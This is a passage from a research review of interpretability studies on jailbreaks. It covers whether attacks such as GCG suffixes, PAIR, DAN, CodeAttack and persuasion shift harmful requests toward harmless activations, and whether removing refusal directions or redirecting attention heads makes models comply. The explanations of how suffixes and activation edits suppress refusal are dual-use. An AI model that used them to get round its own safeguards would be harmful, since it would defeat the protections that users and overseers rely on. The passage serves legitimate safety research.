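They also replaced images with varying amounts of random noise, which is similar to adding neutral text. The shift and the success rate both rose as the images contained less noise and more harmful content. In another test, they paired each harmful request with five generated images, ranked by how well each image matched the text. Closer matches produced larger shifts and more successful jailbreaks, even though the set of requests was the same at every rank. The wrapper's content clearly matters here, but these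 tests measured movement from refused inputs toward jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the jailbreaks came closer to harmless inputs.

### "Toward", "near" or "into"?

Many text jailbreaks move harmful requests toward the harmless group, but this description is accurate only if it specifies the model, layer and axis. Lin and colleagues found that jailbreaks on Vicuna moved requests away from that group on average. Wei and colleagues' results don't establish that jailbreaks move requests toward it in vision-language models.

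Whether a jailbreak prompt counts as "near" the harmless prompts depends on how spread out those prompts are. On the Llama models, Lin and colleagues' successful GCG prompts were on average about halfway between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups, so it would be misleading to call them "near the harmless prompts". The description may suit some PAIR prompts better, since Derya and Sunar's detector missed many of them.

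Saying that jailbreak prompts move harmful requests "into the harmless region" is too strong as a general description. In several models, jailbreak prompts remain distinguishable from the harmless prompts used for comparison, and prompts that overlap on Dang and colleagues' maps could be separate in the full activation space. Some prompts may well have joined the harmless group, especially those that reword the request until little of its harmful language remains. To show that an attack's successful prompts join the harmless group, a study would need to find that a well-trained classifier can't distinguish their activations from those of harmless requests of the same length and form.

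## Does the axis measure perceived harm or the decision to refuse?

Researchers usually fit the harmful–harmless axis to plain harmful requests, which the model refuses, and plain harmless ones, which it answers. The two groups therefore differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them. If a jailbreak prompt shifts a request's activations toward the harmless end, it may have changed the model's representation of how harmful the request is, or only whether the model will refuse.

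A simple model shows how badly the axis confounds the two. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $u$ to an activation and that the tendency to refuse adds another vector $w$. The harmful anchors contain both and the harmless anchors contain neither, so the difference between their averages is $r = u + w$. If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, a jailbreak that removes only $w$ moves the request this fraction of the way to the harmless centre:

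$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the two vectors are equally long, removing only $w$ moves the request 50% of the way, and so does removing only $u$. Successful GCG prompts averaged about halfway along Lin and colleagues' axis on the Llama models, which would fit either account. If $w$ is three times as long as $u$, losing the tendency to refuse moves a request 90% of the way, even though the model still represents it as equally harmful.

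### Requests that separate harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues suggested that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones at the last template token simply because the model accepts both. To test this, they needed harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, where many questions use alarming words in a harmless sense. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. The harmful requests that the models accepted came largely from SORRY-Bench, a test set covering many kinds of harm, because the models refused almost everything in the more common test sets.

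Zhao and colleagues then checked whether these exceptions were closer to refused harmful requests or to accepted harmless ones. On average, all three models gave the same pattern:

| Request | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

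So the activations group mainly by harm at the end of the user's text and mainly by refusal just before the answer. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all three models.

The accepted harmful requests may be milder than the refused ones, which could be why the models accepted them. That would strengthen the result at the last instruction token, since milder requests should lie nearer the harmless group and the accepted ones mostly didn't. But it would weaken the result at the last template token, where mildness could explain some of their closeness to harmless requests.

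*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts in each of the four combinations. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words, although these averaged only 0.23 on a harmfulness probe, compared with 0.98 for the harmful prompts without such words. The paper concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that refusals on XSTest fail to match harm mostly because alarming words trigger unnecessary ones. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' claim that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless. But a jailbreak gets a model to accept a harmful request, so the accepted harmful requests in their test are more relevant here than the refused harmless ones.

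### How different are the two directions?

The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that the activations of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had an average of −0.14.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems that harm and refusal are separate concepts in the model. Both directions come from much the same contrast, mainly between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, but at different tokens. The model may encode the same information differently at an ordinary word and at a template marker. One could test this by computing a direction for something unrelated, such as the language of the request, at both tokens. If those two directions also had a cosine of about 0.1, the low cosine would be little evidence that the model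 separates harm from refusal.

The relationship also varies with the layer and the model. In *HARC*, which introduces a fine-tuning defence against jailbreaks, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. On Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity was between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, but the paper also lists Qwen among the models whose two directions are most entangled at the prompt.

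*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares a harm axis with the change in activation that accompanies refusal in a multilingual model. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 at every layer. The change that accompanies refusal grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, whereas harm was easiest to detect at layer 9. Even at layer 9, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were only 0.95 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify only about 68% of prompts correctly. An axis that separates the groups this poorly may miss much of what the model represents about harm, including any part that overlaps with refusal.

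### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues reached a refusal rate of 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction produced much lower refusal rates on the other two models, perhaps because a harm signal isn't always enough to cause a refusal. Since both directions can produce refusals, we can't tell from the refusals alone what either one represents.

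Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. If the model now represents a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly", whereas if it has only become more likely to refuse, its answer should stay "No".

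On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Results were similar on Llama 3 with a reworded question.

The yoga example lacked this distinction. Arditi and colleagues took their vector from the template tokens, so Zhao and colleagues' results make it more likely that the vector triggered Gemma's refusal directly and that the model then generated a reason. This is still a guess, because neither model in this task was Gemma.

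Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template's. The refusal direction could therefore act directly on the choice of answer word, whereas the harmfulness direction could affect the answer only by changing how the model read the request. When they added the refusal direction to the request's tokens alone, it had almost no effect on how the model judged the request. This comparison is fairer, and it still supports their conclusion.

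The harmfulness direction is not a single direction, either. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each of several categories of harm on Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the other categories' directions, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. They then tried to make the model judge requests from this category as harmless:

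- Subtracting the category's own direction worked on 100% of the requests.
- Subtracting the direction for adult content also worked on 100%.
- Subtracting the average direction across all categories worked on 52%.
- Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked on 32%.

A harmful–harmless axis fitted to a mixture of harms averages over them, so a jailbreak could change how the model represents one kind of harm without moving the request very far along the axis.

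### Which jailbreaks still look harmful?

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which averages the score over all layers and labels a prompt harmful if the average is positive. The table gives the percentage of prompts it labelled correctly. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
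| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, accepted | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless requests, refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

Almost all successful GCG prompts still scored as harmful, so a loss of perceived harm can't easily explain why they worked. By contrast, 58% of successful persuasion prompts scored as harmless on Llama 2, 35% on Llama 3 and 25% on Qwen2. Nearly half of the templates scored as harmless on Qwen2, but none did on the two Llama models.

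Some persuasion prompts may score as harmless because the paraphrasing softened the original request. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, flagged 0%, 6.8% and 17.8% of the prompts in the same three sets, so more than one model evidently rates the paraphrases as mild. Human ratings of each prompt's harm would help show whether the model misjudged dangerous requests or correctly judged softened ones.

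Even without any disguise, 41% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 accepted and 45% of those that Qwen2 accepted scored as harmless on Latent Guard. A jailbreak prompt can therefore score as harmless because the original request already did. Measuring the effect of the persuasion would require scoring each request before and after it was rewritten.

The score also may not measure harmfulness in unfamiliar text. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the Llama 2 version correctly classified 72.7% of unsafe inputs but only 35.3% of safe ones. If it tends to label unusual text harmful, that may partly explain its perfect scores on suffixes and templates. The table doesn't include harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates, which would help test this. The other two versions made the opposite error, missing about two-thirds of the unsafe inputs.

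Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe inputs gives 54% to 58% for the three versions, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results to a narrow set of anchors. Adding a small number of sexual examples (they suggest around 50) raised the Qwen2 version's detection of sexual content on another test from 21.5% to 94.1%. So a low harmfulness score may mean only that the anchors didn't include the relevant kind of harm.

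In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made models comply without a jailbreak wrapper by fine-tuning them on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The requests were worded the same before and after fine-tuning, so the form of a jailbreak could not have affected the scores.

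The same experiment also suggests that the last template token encodes more than the decision to refuse. After fine-tuning, the models accepted both harmful and harmless requests, but the difference between the two groups' activations at that token still worked as a refusal direction when Zhao and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless requests. If the activations at that token reflected only whether the model was about to refuse, most of that difference should have disappeared.

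### DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack

Chua and colleagues measured the two signals separately on Llama 3.1 8B for successful jailbreaks that used DAN, PAIR or CodeAttack, which hides the request in code. At layer 27 they found:

| Prompts | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Active | Active |
| Benign | Inactive | Inactive |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
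| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A single harmful–harmless axis would hide these differences. DAN fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. CodeAttack lies close to the benign prompts on both measures.

The PAIR results contradict the paper's general statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. These prompts succeeded with the refusal signal still active, possibly because some of the answers opened with a refusal before giving harmful help, as He and colleagues saw on Llama 2 7B. If the same happens in Llama 3.1, the refusal signal correctly predicts the first words of the answer but not the outcome. Counting the successful PAIR answers that opened with a refusal would test this.

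PAIR's position also fits poorly with Lin and colleagues' maps, on which PAIR prompts generally lay furthest toward the harmless end. Those maps probably used the last template token, where refusal should matter most according to Zhao and colleagues. The studies used different models and anchors, so their results may not actually conflict.

PAIR's low harmfulness signal is also hard to interpret. The suppression was strongest in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32, and the model has had little chance to compute anything about harm by the first few layers. Chua and colleagues used AdvBench commands as harmful anchors and prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, as harmless ones. PAIR's fluent rewritten prompts may resemble UltraChat in style, which would lower the signal even if the model fully represented the harm. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble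 educational content.

The differences between attacks were less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack again overlapped with the benign prompts, but DAN and PAIR kept moderate to high signals on both measures. In the paper's layer-by-layer account, however, PAIR's harmfulness signal is negative on both models. The pattern in the table is therefore best treated as a result about one model.

Chua and colleagues also studied the model's answers, computing new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens. To get harmful answers for this, they removed the model's refusal direction. Along the new directions, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts grouped with answers to plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack answers lay between that group and the benign answers. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful.

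This is useful for detecting jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence of how the model represented the request. By that point the model is processing its own harmful text, which it could recognise as harmful even if the prompt had fully disguised the request. Chua and colleagues also plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, so the plots don't show how strong the signals usually were. The refusal signal was also high in the DAN and PAIR answers, although the model was complying, so at this stage the direction they call refusal doesn't track whether the model refuses.

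### Do harm features survive?

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to split the activation into smaller features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of the features in the dictionary.

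Yeo and colleagues searched for features that contributed to refusal in seven categories of harm. They classified features that appeared in every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a much larger set of random features. This suggests that harm features help activate refusal features, so a jailbreak could act on either set of features.

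They then compared disguised harmful prompts with rewritten versions that made the harm explicit again. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how much less active the features were in the disguised prompts than in the explicit versions.

| Model and features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, refusal | 73% | 18% |
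| Gemma 2 2B, harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harm | 10% | 5% |

This is one of the few results that bear on claim 2, because it includes failed jailbreaks. On both Llama and Gemma, the activity of refusal features fell about four times as much in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones. Harm features barely changed in either case on Llama. On Gemma they fell substantially, but mostly at the final chat tokens, where Zhao and colleagues would expect activations to mainly reflect the refusal decision.

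The main weakness is how Yeo and colleagues distinguish harm features from refusal features. A feature that represented harm in general would appear in every category, so they would classify it as a refusal feature. Some of the drop in "refusal" could then be a drop in perceived harm. They also considered only features closely aligned with the refusal direction, which may have excluded harm features that have little to do with refusing.

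They also trained a probe on Llama's full activations for plain harmful and harmless prompts. It labelled 97% of successful disguised prompts harmful, but a baseline probe with random features labelled 99% of them harmful. The probes may have been labelling nearly everything harmful, so this result is not strong evidence that the model still represents disguised prompts as harmful.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for signals in attention heads that survive jailbreaks. They used Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, and kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered after an attack. They traced the refusal direction back through earlier layers and found about 20 heads in each model that jailbreaks suppressed and a similar number that became more active.

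The suppressed heads help cause refusal. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the refusal signal from eight of them while the model processed plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about zero to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few heads is therefore enough to produce harmful answers, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real jailbreak works this way.

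Their evidence that harm features survive is less clear, because they measured these features along the refusal direction too. A head that remains active may be representing harm, or it may be supplying part of a refusal signal that other heads outweigh. The surviving signal also weakened when a jailbreak replaced the plain request, with average activity in the middle layers falling by 44% on Llama 2 and 28% on Llama 3. That average ignores sign, so it counts a head that pushes against refusal as active.

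Another problem for this interpretation is that the surviving heads may be responding more to signs of a jailbreak, such as its odd style, than to the harm in the request. The suppressed and surviving heads responded similarly to the words of the original harmful request, but the words added by the attack inhibited the suppressed heads and excited the surviving ones. Better evidence may come from a third group of heads, 80 in Llama 3 and 43 in Llama 2, which distinguished harmful from benign prompts and responded similarly with and without an attack.

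Before these studies, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) suggested that Vicuna still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones under jailbreak. This wouldn't show that a jailbroken request looks as harmful as it did without the jailbreak, because a wrapper that moves every request equally would leave the two kinds just as easy to tell apart.

### Where perceived harm does fall

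The evidence that jailbreaks make requests look harmless is strongest for attacks that rewrite or conceal the request. Many successful persuasion prompts score as harmless at the last instruction token, where the coming refusal seems to have less influence. Harmfulness signals at that token are also low for PAIR on Llama 3.1 and for CodeAttack on both of the models Chua and colleagues studied. Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks lower the signal near the end of the instruction, although the direction they used may not completely separate harm from refusal.

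Yeo and colleagues' experiment suggests that harm features help activate refusal features, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that refusal depends more on harm than on alarming words. A disguise that lowers perceived harm should therefore also weaken the refusal signal. If so, a weak refusal signal at the last template token isn't evidence against a change in perceived harm, because such a change could have caused it.

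The case is much weaker for attacks that leave the request intact. Nearly all successful GCG prompts still scored as harmful on three models, as did template prompts on two of them. DAN prompts kept their harmfulness signal on Llama 3.1. These attacks seem to act mainly on the step from perceived harm to refusal.

A low harmfulness signal has two possible explanations. A persuasive paraphrase may lead the model to represent a dangerous request as acceptable. With CodeAttack, the model may not yet represent what the code asks for, and so may not represent the request's harmfulness at all. The intermediate signal in answers to CodeAttack prompts fits the second explanation, because the content becomes explicit only as the model writes it. Both cases have the same position on the axis, near the harmless prompts.

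## Is moving the representation enough to make a model comply?

If jailbreaks work by shifting a request's representation toward those of harmless prompts, then producing the same shift by other means should also make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers can cause the shift in two ways. They can search for a prompt whose activation lies further toward the harmless end of the axis, or they can keep the prompt and change the activation while the model runs. Searching for a prompt produces text that someone could send to the model, but the new text also changes the activation in many other directions. Changing the activation directly isolates the shift much better, but it may create activations that no prompt would produce.

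### Rewarding prompts for moving

Lin and colleagues applied the first method to two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which generate many candidate prompts, score them and keep the best. The researchers changed the score to reward movement along the acceptance direction, then compared the modified attacks with the originals on 520 AdvBench requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | GCG | GCG, modified | AutoDAN | AutoDAN, modified |
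|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.96% | 69.42% | 13.08% | 15.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.15% | 62.31% | 5.19% | 4.81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.12% | 73.85% | 1.92% | 8.65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.62% | 98.85% | 99.42% | 99.42% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.31% | 80.77% | 59.81% | 46.15% |

GCG's success rate rose by 17 to 36 percentage points on every model except Vicuna, where it was already almost 100%. The modified version ran for fewer search steps than the original, so the gains didn't come from a longer search.

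AutoDAN's results were much weaker. The modified version ran for three times as many steps as the original, but its largest gain on any model was under 7 points, and it lost almost 14 on Gemma. Lin and colleagues point out that AutoDAN relies heavily on random search, and in the runs they plotted, its prompts moved erratically instead of progressing along the axis. This explains the small gains better than it explains the loss on Gemma, where the original score apparently worked better.

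The GCG results show that aiming for the shift helps an attack find jailbreaks, but not that the shift alone is enough, because each new suffix also changes the activation in other ways. The search also stopped at the first success, so the 69% success rate is the share of requests for which it found a working suffix, not the share of suffixes producing a large shift that worked.

The improvement on Gemma is a further reason for doubt. Gemma's harmful and harmless anchors barely separate, so moving along the line between their centres shouldn't help much. Yet the modified attack had 49% fewer failures than the original on Gemma, compared with 48% fewer on Llama 2 7B, 49% on Llama 2 13B and 39% on Llama 3 8B. Perhaps Gemma's axis contains more information about refusal than the overlap suggests. Or the new score may help GCG for a reason unrelated to harmfulness, such as being easier to optimise.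 Lin and colleagues didn't test a score that rewards movement in an unrelated direction, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Prompts that moved further but failed

The same experiment suggests that moving the representation is not enough to make a model comply. On Llama 2 7B, the modified attack's failed prompts were on average 32.6 units from the harmless centre, closer than the original attack's successful prompts at 45.5. No cutoff distance therefore separates successful prompts from failed ones, even for one model and two versions of one attack.

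The modified attack's successful prompts were even closer to the harmless centre, at 24.8 units, so position was still somewhat related to success. But the difference between its failed and successful prompts was only about 8 units, compared with 27 for the original attack. Rewarding the shift moved the failed prompts much closer to the harmless centre without making them succeed.

Some of these failures may not be refusals. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the request was for guidance on physically harming people, but the suffix changed the task so much that the model offered an estimation exercise instead. Lin and colleagues attribute such off-topic answers to optimising too far, and limited the search partly to avoid them.

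If most of the failures were off-topic answers, the shift might be enough to prevent a refusal but not to produce harmful help. Lin and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, but their examples also include a refusal.

Like the original GCG prompts, the modified ones transferred poorly to other models. Of the first 100 that Lin and colleagues made for Llama 2 7B, 75 worked on that model, 15 on Vicuna, 6 on Llama 3 8B, 4 on Gemma and 1 on Llama 2 13B. On GPT-3.5, 24 worked, compared with 30 of the original GCG prompts. Poor transfer would be evidence that moving the representation isn't enough if the prompts had also moved far along the other models' axes, but Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether they had.

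### Rewarding movement in another direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues come closer to providing the missing control in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They studied why a GCG suffix made for one request often works on others. For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations of request and suffix per model.

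For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction and how far it moved the activation perpendicular to it. They used both measurements and the plain request's position on the refusal direction to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

A larger push made success more likely on all four models, and it was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna 13B. With the other measurements at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama 2 7B, but by only about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. Since the data include failed jailbreaks, this is good evidence for claim 2, at least for GCG suffixes. On Llama 3.2, however, the push, the other two measurements and their interactions together explained only 19% of the variation in success.

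Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then changed GCG's score on Llama 3.2, using 20 requests that the model refused when asked plainly. One version rewarded the push and another rewarded movement at right angles to the refusal direction. They tried six strengths for each reward.

| Rewarded movement | No reward | Best strength | Strongest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from refusal | 1.38% | 2.14% | 1.01% |
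| At right angles to refusal | 1.45% | 2.65% | 0.10% |

Rewarding sideways movement helped at least as much as rewarding the push. So if rewarding a movement raises the success rate, that isn't good evidence that the movement was toward something the model represents as harmless. The sideways result is less certain because it rests on few successes, 53 out of 2,000 combinations at the best strength and 29 out of 2,000 without the reward. The suffixes may also have moved along the refusal direction, even though the score didn't reward that.

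The strongest rewards reduced success below the baseline, possibly because they outweighed the part of GCG's score that favours the start of a helpful answer. If so, moving away from refusal doesn't replace the effect of that part. The success rates are much lower than in Lin and colleagues' experiment partly because each suffix was tested on all 20 requests, not just the one it was made for.

In another test, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase the requests. They compared how far each rephrasing moved the request along the refusal direction with how much it changed the suffixes' success rate. Rephrasings that lay further from refusal were slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen2.5 3B and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

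### Changing the activation directly

Arditi and colleagues used the second method, changing the activations but not the prompt. They tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's answers to 100 harmful requests before and after removing the refusal direction from its activations.

Removing the direction made the models refuse far less often. On Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, as in the yoga example. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) ran both kinds of check on two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, before using their refusal directions in its analysis.

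Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. This is closer to the hypothesis, because at the chosen layer it moves the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one:

$$\mu_{\text{harmful}} - r = \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

On Llama 3 8B, this worked about as well as removing the direction, with 1% of answers containing a refusal phrase and 16% judged safe. The wording of the requests did not change, so the results are strong evidence that a large enough change along this direction can stop a model from refusing.

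A model can comply with a request's form without giving a harmful answer, which is why the 1% and 15% figures differ. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a version of Llama 3 70B without the direction began its reply with an offer to help, then explained that the Earth is round. The refusal-phrase measure didn't count this reply as a refusal, but the classifier labeled it safe.

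The results also don't show that the model now classifies the request as harmless. Arditi and colleagues say the direction could represent harm or danger, but in Zhao and colleagues' task, changing a refusal direction generally didn't change the model's judgement of harm.

### How the intervention differs from a jailbreak

Maps of activation space usually show one token at one layer, but Arditi and colleagues changed activations much more widely. They removed the direction at every token and every layer, and in a separate intervention subtracted the difference in averages at every token of one layer. These results don't show that a shift at the last token alone would be enough to make a model comply.

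The size of the movement also differs. Subtracting the difference between the two averages moves a request the whole distance between them, while successful GCG prompts on the Llama models were on average only about halfway between Lin and colleagues' centres. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers, but a full shift could be enough to make a model comply even if half a shift isn't.

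The directions may also differ. Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate direction for each layer and each template token after the request, then chose the one that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the answers to harmless requests. They excluded roughly the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might control only the opening words of a refusal. Lin and colleagues' axis comes from the last layer, where moving an activation could change the first word of the answer without changing anything the model had computed about harm.

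Removing a direction doesn't necessarily move a request to where the harmless prompts are. It sets the request's component along that direction to zero, but Yu and colleagues note that harmless prompts may not lie near zero. In small early experiments, they found that setting the component to zero seriously degraded the models' performance, so they set it to the average for harmless prompts instead. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a direction caused little loss of general ability on most tests, so the side effects may depend on the model and on how researchers choose the direction.

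Subtraction moves harmful requests toward the harmless ones, but it also pushes harmless requests beyond their usual region. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the model's average prediction error on its own earlier answers to harmless requests from 0.195 to 0.441. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction instead, the error was only 0.213. The model may therefore stop refusing partly because subtraction has disrupted other processing.

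### When removing the direction isn't enough

Whether removing the direction is enough to make a model comply also depends on the rest of the input. Arditi and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The GCG figures are for suffixes tuned separately to each request.

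| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |

On the Llama 2 models, removing the direction usually led to a harmful answer without the system prompt but rarely did with it. Llama 2's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as helpful. But the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because when Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 7B the Llama 2 system prompt, its rate of harmful answers fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

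On all three Llama 2 models with the system prompt in place, GCG succeeded more often than removing the direction did, and on the 70B model it succeeded about eight times as often. If GCG worked only by weakening this direction, removing it completely should have worked at least as well. GCG suffixes must therefore have some other effect in these models, such as making the start of a helpful answer more likely.

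Alternatively, the system prompt may change which direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues appear to have calculated the Llama 2 directions without a system prompt, so they may have removed the wrong direction for prompts that include one. They could check this by recalculating the direction with the system prompt present. If removing the new direction worked as often as GCG, the table would no longer be evidence that GCG does more than removing the direction does.

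### How a suffix can weaken the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined how a real jailbreak affects the direction. They used Qwen 1.8B and a single GCG-style suffix that worked on many requests. They compared each of 128 harmful requests on its own, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

At the last token, the random suffixes left the activation strongly aligned with the refusal direction. The jailbreak suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The random suffixes also added length and gibberish, so neither explains the drop. Few studies of the shift include a control like this.

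On plain harmful requests, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the request. When the jailbreak suffix was present, they attended more to the suffix and less to the request, and they contributed much less to the refusal direction. A suffix could therefore leave the request unchanged and still weaken refusal by drawing attention away from it.

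This is a plausible account of how the suffix works, and it fits Yin and colleagues' finding that weakening a few heads can produce harmful answers. But Arditi and colleagues only described what changed inside the model. They didn't restore the heads' usual attention to see whether the model would refuse again. They wanted to study more suffixes and models, but had trouble finding suffixes that worked broadly. Because their analysis covers only one model and one suffix, they caution that it doesn't fully explain such attacks.

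### More than one direction controls refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that mediate refusal, not the "single direction" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. They searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting one average activation from another. Adding a suitable direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

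Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone is the set of directions formed by mixing a few basic ones in any non-negative proportions. In a two-dimensional cone, for example, the two basic directions and every such mixture of them control refusal. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support cones with more dimensions, but in models of every size, the least effective directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew.

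Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one, the standard direction became weaker in later layers. Removing the standard direction weakened the other one too. This could also explain why rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction helped in Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' experiment, since such movement in one layer may weaken the refusal direction in later layers.

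Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that met a stricter test of independence, in which removing one direction does not change the strength of another at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them produced harmful answers more often than removing a random direction, though the effect was smaller for the directions they found later. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate of harmful answers kept rising as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more produced harmful answers more often than removing the standard direction.

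A model might have directions that control refusal when researchers change them but that no prompt affects. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained GCG suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it. So prompts can weaken at least one refusal direction that differs from the standard one.

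However, this doesn't show that the suffixes worked by weakening that direction. The search also used GCG's usual reward for starting a helpful answer, and the main results don't show how much the suffixes weakened the standard direction. If they weakened both directions, either change could explain why the suffixes succeeded.

There may also be fewer separate mechanisms than directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions to produce the same target answers, which they had generated with the standard refusal direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be. Some of the directions could affect the same final step toward refusal from different starting points.

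*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals based on safety, a lack of ability, or an unclear request. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If different directions have such similar effects, we can't infer from the effect of steering which direction a jailbreak prompt changed.

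### Controlling refusal versus explaining a jailbreak

A hypothetical example shows why a direction that can control refusal may not explain a particular jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals, A and B, is greater than 1.

| Case | A | B | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
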